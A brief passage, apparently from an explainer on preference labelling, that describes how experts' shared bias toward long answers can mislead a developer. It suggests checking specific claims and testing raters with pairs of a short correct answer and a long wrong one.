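If the experts also prefer long answers, their labels will support the wrong bloc of raters, and collecting more expert labels will only make the developer more confident in that bloc. On factual questions, the developer can reduce this risk by asking experts to verify specific claims instead of choosing the better answer. The developer could also test both experts and raters with pairs that contain a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one.
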